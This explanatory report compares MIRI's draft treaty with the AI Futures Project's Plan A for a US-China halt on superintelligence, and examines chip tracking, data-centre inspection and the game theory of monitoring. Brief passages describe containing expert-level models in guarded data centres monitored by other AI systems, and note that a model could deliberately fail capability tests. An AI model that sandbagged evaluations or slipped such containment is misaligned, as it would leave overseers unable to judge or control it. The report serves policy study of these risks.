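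Both proposals begin with an agreement between the United States and China, and both depend on controlling AI chips. They differ on how capable AI should be when states halt its development, and on what to do with the time gained.

### MIRI's draft treaty

States that join MIRI's treaty would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone within their borders from building it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how close to that point AI can safely get, so the draft also bans work that materially advances towards it. The draft treats anyone who breaks its limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence.

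The most precise limits apply to training, the process that sets a model's parameters. Scher and colleagues measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; US and Chinese inspectors must approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

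Inspectors from both countries would be at the site, and either side could refuse. The developer would have to show its code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. An international technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The top limit is lower than the amount of computation developers had already used by 2025. Training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because the same amount of computation produces a better model every year. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend has held since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, a developer could now train an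 equally good model with about half the computation the limit allows.

The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable. Anyone could own up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, or their equivalent, without supervision. Larger clusters could operate only in monitored facilities, and the coalition would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, so at full speed they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

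Better algorithms would gradually make both limits ineffective. At a threefold improvement each year, the coalition would have to lower the 16-chip allowance to less than one chip within three years to keep the same protection. A single discovery can also bring a sudden gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. The draft therefore restricts research too, including research that would make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope to keep the ban narrow, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work it covers.

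The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council. They would be its only members at first, though other powerful states might join later. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the head of that body could change the limits alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues suggest giving Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, the same position it has under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), where it accepts international inspections without being a party.

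States that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure. States that refused would lose access to the relevant chips and chipmaking equipment, and could face sanctions and visa bans. If a state still worked towards superintelligence, the coalition could disrupt its project by other means. Barnett and Scher's judgment that a halt carries a low risk of war therefore depends on nearly every state joining. Scher and colleagues expect this, because few states could hold out against the United States and China together.

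They propose to build the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding more demanding ones as political will grows. The full halt could last for decades. It might end once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over many years, experts agreed on methods that work for superintelligence, and states had strong controls on misuse.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it then, but that the political will didn't exist. In terms of the four tests, they judged that a halt passed on effect, checking and time, and failed on willingness.

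The technical half of that judgement may already be out of date. It assumes that no existing model can cause a catastrophe or do a large part of AI research by itself. If one can, inspectors must control how people run models as well as how they train them, which Scher and colleagues say would take more invasive measures. By August 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, described AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. It also reported empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but was less certain about how much this would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be. A halt signed now might therefore need stricter terms than the draft's, or require some models already in use to be withdrawn.

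### Plan A

Kokotajlo and his five co-authors call Plan A a recommendation, not a forecast. They assume that the American government makes good decisions, then try to predict what would follow. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, without which companies would have built superintelligence in 2030. The authors chose those dates to make the story concrete. They think companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and they want something like Plan A to happen soon.

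A contributor to the project describes its main terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate nearly all the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both can audit. ITmedia's *Avoiding AI-caused catastrophe requires a US-China agreement*, an article in Japanese, sets out the timeline:

- **2029:** The two countries pause the development of new models. Existing models keep running.
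- **By 2030:** Most of the world's countries join a consortium that oversees AI development.
- **2030 to 2035:** Developers train better models under a cap at the level of top human experts.
- **2035 to 2039:** The cap stays in place while researchers work on alignment.
- **From 2040:** Governments relax the rules, and AI advances to superintelligence.

The pause of 2029 is therefore short. In the early 2030s the two countries raise a ceiling on capabilities at the same pace, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train models up to it and sell them worldwide. The long pause comes in the mid-2030s, when the models are about as good as the best human experts. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

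Under the plan, copies of the expert-level models would do most jobs during the stop, and billions of other copies would work on alignment. The models might be unreliable, so the plan depends on containing them. They would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them. Astral Codex Ten concedes that this would not hold a superintelligence, which is why the cap comes first.

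By 2035, AI does about 85% of all work, the economy grows by roughly 100% a year, and the American government pays every citizen a dividend. This unprecedented growth creates a problem for the deal. If one country's economy grew by 150% a year and the other's by 100%, the faster one would grow about ninefold relative to the other in ten years. Plan A therefore confines the fastest growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

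Making all AI research public would be almost the opposite of MIRI's approach. Companies could not hide a dangerous discovery, and dozens of them around the world would catch up with the leaders. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *total research transparency would be nice* favours openness because researchers could learn which developments are frightening and stop pursuing them.

Plan A also lets each side undo the other's gains if the deal fails, an arrangement it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country's newest computers are kept where the other can reach them, so a country that breaks the agreement can expect to lose the computers it would need to win. Suppose this cut the value of winning alone from 10 to 5 in the worked example of two racing states. A state that raced while its rival paused would then expect 4 − 0.2C, which is less than the 4 it gets from pausing,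 however small the catastrophe. The states would no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, but a state that was sure its rival would race would still race at any C below 75. The provision therefore makes an existing deal safer but doesn't give two distrustful governments a reason to sign one.

The authors do not expect Plan A to happen. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, report that the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance, and see about a 15% risk of catastrophe even if it happens. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports estimates of 3–15% from individual authors. The difference may come from the wording, since "something like" Plan A covers more outcomes than the plan itself.

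### When to stop, and what the time is for

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When development stops | On signing | Briefly in 2029, then at the level of top human experts |
| For how long | Possibly decades | Until about 2040 |
| What continues | Existing models, small training runs, specialised AI | Existing models, then better ones up to the cap, with rapid economic growth |
| AI research | Restricted | Public |
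| If a state builds anyway | Sanctions, then disruption | The other side can destroy its newest computers |

The choice between the two agreements depends mostly on whether expert-level AI can safely help solve alignment. Scher and colleagues doubt it, because the first such systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Safe help would also require either systems that are already aligned or a way to get honest work out of systems that are not, and they think both are unlikely. They also argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so a developer who plans to stop just short of them may develop them anyway.

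Plan A addresses part of this. Scher and colleagues mainly criticised companies that would automate alignment research in the middle of a race, and they concede that this approach might work if developers were much more careful than they are now. Plan A removes the race and allows years for the work. But it can't remove the risk of overshooting, because both governments would have to recognise when AI reaches the level of top human experts, using tests that a model could deliberately fail.

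The AI Futures Project argues against a longer halt. The LessWrong post *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* gives two of its reasons. The first is that a complete pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades and the race would resume, possibly in worse circumstances. The second is that the longer a pause lasted, the more likely a secret project would be to succeed. Astral Codex Ten adds that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, accumulate while the world waits for AI that might prevent them. These are reasons to use the time quickly, but they don't show that expert-level AI is safe enough to use.

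People also disagree about what anyone would do with extra decades. In a LessWrong discussion of Plan A, one reader suggested using them to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people would decide about superintelligence. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that a large rise across the whole population was very unlikely even within 60 years. Yet the project lists a long, complete halt, called Plan S, among its alternatives, and one of its members wrote in the same discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

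They also disagree about open research. Another reader argued that if researchers keep publishing, someone will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make superintelligence possible on modest hardware, and controls on data centres will then not help. This reader wanted restrictions on publishing, with Chinese officials and researchers permanently present in American laboratories and their American counterparts in Chinese ones. The project's side replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress. Another participant objected that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing.

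Keeping research secret therefore protects better against small groups, while publishing it protects better against the two governments and the leading companies. Both approaches fail if the algorithm appears before anyone knows how to align the result.

### The comparison with the nuclear treaty

MIRI modelled its preamble on that of the NPT, which came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. Critics point out that nuclear weapons spread anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty and built them, and North Korea signed, left and built them. Scher and colleagues accept this. They say the NPT probably kept the number of nuclear states lower, but that even one superintelligence built outside their own treaty could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. By that standard, a treaty that worked only as well as the NPT would fail.

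They reply that their draft is stricter. The NPT forbids its nuclear members to help others acquire weapons, whereas the MIRI draft also obliges members to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against anyone who tries to build superintelligence. Nonmembers would lose access to advanced AI chips. The chip supply also gives the coalition more power over outsiders than many treaties have. Astral Codex Ten notes that only a few companies can design these chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of those two countries.

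Unlike a nuclear weapon, which protects the state that builds it, a superintelligence that nobody can control would endanger its builder too. This should make cheating less attractive to a government that believes the danger is real. But a government that thought its own engineers could control the system would have at least as much reason to cheat as North Korea had. Scher and colleagues caution that past treaties show states can adopt such measures, but not that the measures would work for AI.

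### Giving up the American lead

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their treaty. American companies could keep selling their existing models, but they could not use their larger stock of chips to stay ahead. Plan A goes further by deliberately helping companies in other countries catch up. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is one reason China might agree, because a country that is behind benefits from an agreement that makes the two sides equal. Helping foreign companies catch up also makes the deal harder for Washington to accept.

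The main reply is that the lead is worth less than it seems. The AI Futures Project doubts that the winner of the race will be far ahead or will use a narrow lead to slow down. A lead of months would also be too short if alignment takes decades.

This reply will not persuade someone who shares Amodei's view that developers can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Such a reader would think the United States was giving up a real advantage to avoid a danger it could manage. The reply also does not address the use of a lead as a bargaining tool. Fist and colleagues, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, want the United States to extend its lead partly to gain leverage in negotiations, while also funding verification technology and keeping cooperation possible.

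Using the lead this way only works if the American government is willing to give it up later in exchange for a deal. Scher and colleagues warn that while it waits, chips spread, and states may start to build secret facilities that they probably don't have now. Waiting could therefore give American negotiators more to offer but make an enforceable agreement less likely.

The economic cost may be smaller than opponents expect, at least at first. Semafor's *View* column on Plan A argues that current AI could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, as long as more data centres were built. But the column defends a pause of a couple of years, and its argument gets weaker the longer a halt lasts.

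### What would remain if a halt collapsed

According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project estimates about a 48% chance that its Plan A agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. At a constant annual risk, this is about 6% a year, which would give an agreement roughly a 14% chance of lasting thirty years intact. The true rate would change with leaders and circumstances, and it might fall as a treaty became established. Even so, MIRI's halt would have to be much more durable than the AI Futures Project expects its own agreement to be.

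A halt that collapses early can still be useful. Scher and colleagues think that even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, though it might not be enough. The more serious objection is that chips would keep accumulating during the halt, so developers would resume the race with far more compute than they had before.

MIRI's draft is open to this objection because it lets factories keep making chips as long as inspectors can track them. If the agreement collapsed, developers could start very large training runs almost at once. But if the research restrictions had held until then, their algorithms would be little better than before, and nobody would have models much more capable than those that existed at signing. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version in which states decommission the chips and the supply chain. A state that broke that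 agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this version because they wanted to keep the benefits of existing AI and thought a more permissive treaty had a better chance politically.

A collapse of Plan A in the late 2030s would be more dangerous. Models as good as the best human experts would already exist in large numbers, the methods for building them would be public, and the world would have far more compute. The step to superintelligence could be short. The provision that lets each side destroy the other's newest computers is meant for this situation, but it depends on each government being willing to use it during a crisis. A government that expected a collapse might destroy the other's computers first, for fear of losing its own.

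A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested a compromise, "Plan A*", which would tightly restrict the supply of compute but let algorithms improve. The participant thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Fewer chips would remain after a collapse, but more efficient algorithms would make each one more useful.

### Would governments sign?

Friedman mainly objects that Plan A treats a shared interest as a workable bargain. The United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still fail to find terms that each would be better off keeping than breaking. He adds that nobody can test a policy by assuming the political change it requires. Semafor's columnist found the scenario "a bit like a fairy tale" for the same reason.

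Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes a government that follows the group's advice. According to Astral Codex Ten, only the Americans are assumed to act wisely, and the authors tried to make China and other countries behave as they really would. This is a fair defence of the exercise, since a government that wanted a deal would need to know whether good terms existed. But the authors themselves consider a deal unlikely, and this defence doesn't make it more likely.

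The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also criticizes the terms of Plan A, which explain in detail how to make compute use visible but include no procedures for reaching decisions. The two countries have to raise the cap together, and they will sometimes disagree about whether the next step is safe. Under MIRI's rules, the limits stay where they are if the countries disagree about a proposed change, so the more cautious country prevails. This rule is clear, but it gives each government a permanent veto over the other's AI industry.

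A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that private companies would still be in charge by then. The reader argued that a government that believed in superintelligence would take the companies over, and one that didn't would have no reason to make a deal with China. But a government that didn't believe in superintelligence might still want a deal to prevent cyberattacks or biological weapons. A government takeover is plausible, but it need not rule out a halt, since a few state projects could be easier to stop than many private ones, as Barnett and Scher suggested.

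Others think a deal is possible but a treaty is not. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government, told Liron Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is "a non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He also said that nobody yet has the technology to confirm that China has stopped. He expects a disaster to come first, such as a power failure that affects 93 million people for a month and kills two million, after which the American and Chinese presidents would settle the matter directly.

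Both groups hope to be ready for such a moment. MIRI wants measures that leaders can adopt quickly, and Astral Codex Ten says that the AI Futures Project published Plan A so that a plan would exist when a crisis came. Some preparation could start now. Fist and colleagues recommend that the United States fund verification technology and set thresholds for dangerous AI research, although they are not sure that slowing development would do more good than harm.

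### Who supports a halt

The broadest public call for a halt is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. This is close to the aim of MIRI's treaty, although signing the statement did not mean endorsing limits on chips or research. The statement is also fairly compatible with Plan A, which delays superintelligence while letting other AI advance.

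Employees of AI companies asked for something weaker in an open letter in the summer of 2026. According to Fist and colleagues, they called on governments to "pace" frontier development. Pacing could mean a cap, but Fist and colleagues interpret it more narrowly to mean that once automated AI research passes a dangerous threshold, governments should give companies reasons to move resources from the riskiest work to safety and to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

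American polls show widespread unease. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article from the autumn of 2026, collects several:

- **Pew Research, March 2026:** 50% were more concerned than excited about the use of AI in daily life.
- **Gallup, spring 2026:** 71% opposed the construction of AI data centres in their area.
- **Reuters/Ipsos, autumn 2026:** three in four felt that AI companies were not doing enough to make sure their products don't seriously harm society.

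None of these poll questions was about a halt or an agreement with China. Someone could want stricter safety rules and no data centre nearby, and still want the United States to build superintelligence first. But the polls suggest that a politician who proposed limits would not face a public enthusiastic about the race.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. It would apply only to the United States, so Chinese developers, who are only months behind, could catch up during the pause.

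## Whether a halt could be checked, and for how long

Both draft agreements depend on inspection because the two governments would not trust each other. Inspectors would need to know how many AI chips each country has, which data centres hold them, what the chips are doing, and whether researchers are still looking for better methods. Each of these is harder to check than the one before, because a data centre is a large building, while a training run is activity inside one and a new algorithm may fit on a page.

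Most verification proposals start with chips, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the main reasons. Developers can't build frontier models without enormous computing power, and large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, also makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

### Finding the chips

Each government would first declare its chips and data centres, and the other would compare the declaration with the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to check afterwards that the chips stay where they are. Inspectors could count them and install cameras as soon as the host country let them in. Alternatively, special mechanisms on the chips could report their location. Satellite images don't require the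 host's consent, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests them as one tool among several.

Plan A estimates that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. According to Astral Codex Ten, it also estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

Smuggling under American export controls is a reason for some caution about these figures. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (chips counted by their computing power relative to Nvidia's H100) into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Under a treaty China would have to declare these chips, but if it wanted a hidden reserve, it could start with them, because they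 can't be traced through sales records.

Intelligence agencies may find chips that sales records miss. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (February 2026) relayed a report that American officials believed the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a data centre in Inner Mongolia full of Nvidia chips that export controls should have kept out of China. The officials were unsure how DeepSeek had obtained them.

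A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, quotes the project's estimate that China could secretly divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the deal. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The reader thought this was dangerously large, since it might be enough to simulate more than a million human brains. An author replied that the figure doesn't account for the chance of detection, and that Plan A deliberately relies on growth in compute and limits progress in algorithms, because a secret project could copy only the algorithms.

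The post estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute makes the final stage of AI progress about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, someone who writes as one of the plan's modellers says that a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. If the slowdown scales the same way up to a thirtyfold cut, the secret project would need about 14 years, or between 6 and 22 at the ends of the interval, to do what a leading company could have done in one year with its pre-deal compute.

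The commenter puts the chance that such a project matches top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10%, well below the chance that the deal collapses. These numbers come from people who want the plan to work, and the follow-up post admits that team members had different intuitions about secret projects.

### Watching a declared data centre

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its chips are running an approved model or training a new one. The leading proposal is to record all the data that enters and leaves the chips, then repeat a random sample of the computations on a separate computer. If the results don't match the record, the operator has been running something else. If inspectors repeat only 0.1% of the computations, they have a 63% chance of catching an operator who hides 1,000 forbidden ones, and a 99% chance of catching one who hides 5,000.

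*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to produce such records even when the two sides have no processor that both trust. It covers only declared clusters, not undeclared chips.

The working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that checking only totals, such as the amount of computation in a training run, will not be enough. MIRI's draft sets its limits as totals, so its inspectors would also need evidence about what the computation was for. The draft partly provides this by requiring developers to show their code and data.

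Nobody has the verification technology ready. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes requires special-purpose hardware in every data centre. Astral Codex Ten says Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years. The engineering company Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) that it is building a pilot system on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Governments that signed an agreement now would have to rely on chip counts, visits and intelligence until something better was available.

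### Checking research

MIRI's draft also restricts research, which is harder to observe. Aaron Scher, its first author, has since examined how governments could check compliance. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 measures, five of which are not verification in the usual sense but could still raise confidence:

| Aim | Measures | Examples | What they would miss |
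|---|---|---|---|
| Find secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants | A small project whose members stay silent |
| Monitor declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, record-keeping | Work done elsewhere |
| Check declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what users ask AI models to do | Anything on undeclared chips |
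| Stop dangerous tools from spreading | 3 | Better security for models and algorithms | Methods that are already public or stolen |

Many of the measures have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, under a programme that gives them 10–30% of the penalties the regulator collects. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member state, but no member has ever used that right, so the treaty is weaker evidence that such inspections would happen in a dispute between great powers.

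Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence would work best against secret projects, and automated checks of code and AI use would work best in declared organisations. Whistleblower schemes and interviews would be easy to set up, but most methods for checking chips need further research. Scher also expects a ban to deter most people. By an informal estimate, worldwide effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level.

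Secret data centres are the hardest problem on the list. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. MIRI's draft lets anyone own 16 without supervision, so its limit on chips would not have stopped that work.

A method that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, and large experiments are easier to detect. Scher therefore values a rule requiring inspectors to check the code of all training on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. Someone could still discover a better algorithm in secret, but couldn't use it on the largest machines without showing it to the inspectors.

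A secret research project currently needs skilled people, who may talk, as well as chips. Automation would weaken this defence, because once AI systems can do the research themselves, a project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher is uncertain overall and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

### Smaller and more scattered training

Inspectors would also see less over time if training needed fewer chips. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, then in a little over four years a country that hid 1% of today's chips could do training that would now take all of today's chips.

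Astral Codex Ten accepts that a halt will eventually become impossible to check. Once anyone can train a dangerous model on hardware like a university's, either government could hide a few scattered machines. Plan A is meant to finish before then, within a few decades at most.

Developers can also spread training over several places. The chips in a training run normally exchange large updates constantly, so developers put them in one place and connect them with very fast links. Newer methods need far less communication. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, had about 20 groups of chips exchange compressed updates once every 30 steps. This used roughly 4,400 times less data than sending full updates at every step.

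The compression and schedule used for Covenant-72B undermine one of the simpler ways to check a declared data centre, which is to slow the links between racks so that answers to users get through but training updates do not. At 10 megabytes a second, sending a full update for a model with a trillion parameters would take more than a day. If each step takes ten seconds of computing, training would be about 10,000 times slower. With Covenant-72B's methods, it would be only about ten times slower.

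Covenant-72B is far smaller than frontier models, and nobody has shown publicly that its decentralised training method works as well with thousands of groups. But the trend is a reason to track chips from the factory rather than search for suspicious buildings, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends. Scher suggests that an agreement might have to ban research on decentralised training because it threatens inspections.

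### How much checking is enough

Inspections can miss some violations as long as they make cheating not worth the risk and detect it early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, works out what this requires, using Plan A as its main example.

Suppose two countries agree to pause for three years, with one six months behind the other. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. Copying closes about 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first, but there is less to copy as the gap narrows. So if the leader stops and the follower does not, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. The leader has the same 12 months to respond, if it can restart immediately.

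In the example each country values survival at 1 and control over the technology at 4, which the two share equally unless only one of them advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, which is 2.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
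|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance and get 1.0.

Now suppose the countries monitor each other. If one advances secretly and the other finds out in time, the other restarts and both get 1.0. Otherwise, the cheater gets 3.2. If the probability of timely detection is q, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which is no better than the 2.5 from complying once q is at least 0.32.

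A 32% chance of detection is therefore enough for deterrence, but a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. Such an agreement protects against a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but much less against one that is reckless or overvalues victory. Cutting the success rate to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month even at the start, which is more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

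Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0, or 1.5, from cooperation, so neither will accept monitoring that costs more than that. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings a month while a country is cheating, and sets its cost at 27m for each country. The highest m either will accept is therefore 1.5/27, or about 0.056, which means one finding every 18 months on average. The chance of a finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches the 32% needed to deter cheating when mw is 0.383. Dividing 0.383 by 1.5/27 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, monitoring that deters cheating costs more than the gain from cooperation.

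The threat to restart must also be believable. It is believable here, because a country that finds its rival cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting. But with the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's own scenario, where a full race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join the race. Monitoring then cannot deter the follower, however thorough it is. With these risks, Gan finds that cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, until month 10.4. When a race is dangerous enough to justify a halt, the threat to race can therefore be less effective at enforcing it.

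### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, both countries keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the speed of research grows with its square root, doubling every year. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to close it with. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. At month 18.9 it drops below the critical 6.89 months, and from then on the two countries are no longer willing to pay for enough monitoring.

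A fixed inspection standard can fail for the same reason. Suppose a treaty requires inspectors to detect any breakout within a year. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and the inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

Other assumptions change the date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
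|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
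| The countries are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer. Gan's simulation suggests that it would cut the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause by about a third. If the 10% risk in the example fell by that much, the value of cooperating would rise from 2.5 to 2.6 and the critical window would shorten to 5.44 months.

The date depends on how fast compute grows, and recent estimates of that rate differ. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Refitting Gan's follower to a nine-month doubling, with the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, moves the date from month 18.9 to about month 27.

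But Epoch AI also reported, in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), that the capacity to run AI agents had grown much faster, largely because of newer chips. It doubled about every five and a half months, though Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. If agents do most of the research in a breakout, Gan's six months may be closer to the truth. In the model, only compute growth shortens the window, so a treaty that froze the supply of chips would stop the window from shrinking. In reality, algorithms could still improve and shorten it further.

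### What Gan assumes

The dates depend on assumed values and are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and chose the monitoring cost and catastrophe probabilities as illustrations too. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project. The lag is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese developers, but nobody has measured how fast a follower catches up with a leader that has stopped. In the example, inspectors never raise a false alarm, but a real government would have to decide whether to end the agreement over an ambiguous finding.

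Gan also counts it as a defeat when the follower overtakes the paused leader, even briefly. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake a leader that waits all three years, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the level beyond top human experts first, at month 39.6. If only the final result matters, this breakout fails. The temporary lead is still a problem if the follower can use it, for example to launch a cyberattack.

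Monitoring may also be much cheaper than in the example, where deterring cheating at the start of the pause uses up 57% of each country's gain from cooperation. Plan A estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add only 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre. If that is right, the cost is unlikely to end the agreement. But this hardware would monitor declared data centres, and finding hidden ones depends mostly on intelligence work, whose cost and success rate are much harder to estimate.

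Gan's follower doesn't need many chips to cheat. Its own research is about as fast as the leader's would be on 1.7% of the leader's compute, and it gets the rest of its progress by copying. A hidden reserve as large as Plan A considers possible might therefore be enough to catch up with a frozen frontier, but it would be far too small to advance beyond it quickly.

### A five-year pause

Plan A's long stop would last from 2035 to 2040, and in the basic example cooperation is supportable for less than a third of that time. Halving the cost of monitoring helps more than the table shows. Month 31.8 is only the point in the three-year pause after which the planned restart would come before a breakout could succeed. In a five-year pause, Gan's catch-up equation gives about month 37 instead. By the final months, the follower would need little more than one month to catch up, and monitoring would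 have to cost about a sixth of the original amount to keep the agreement going.

Plan A is also meant to make the two countries equal, which shortens the time each has to respond. Gan finds that an agreement between countries with equal capability and compute is possible only if a breakout needs a lead of at least 6.89 months to be decisive. This is a serious problem for Plan A, since its pause comes at a level of AI where a few months of secret progress might matter a great deal.

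The plan's threat to destroy a cheater's newest computers would help the agreement last longer. If a country caught cheating got 0 instead of 1.0, a 22% chance of detection would be enough, the critical window would fall to about 4.4 months, and the date would move to around month 31. Combined with cheaper monitoring and slower growth in compute, the threat could plausibly cover five years. Without any of these three, the agreement would need to end early or become much stricter over time.

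### When openness is itself a danger

Gan counts only the financial cost of monitoring. Coe and Vaynman (2020), whom Gan cites, argue that arms control agreements are rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how to copy, sabotage or target it.

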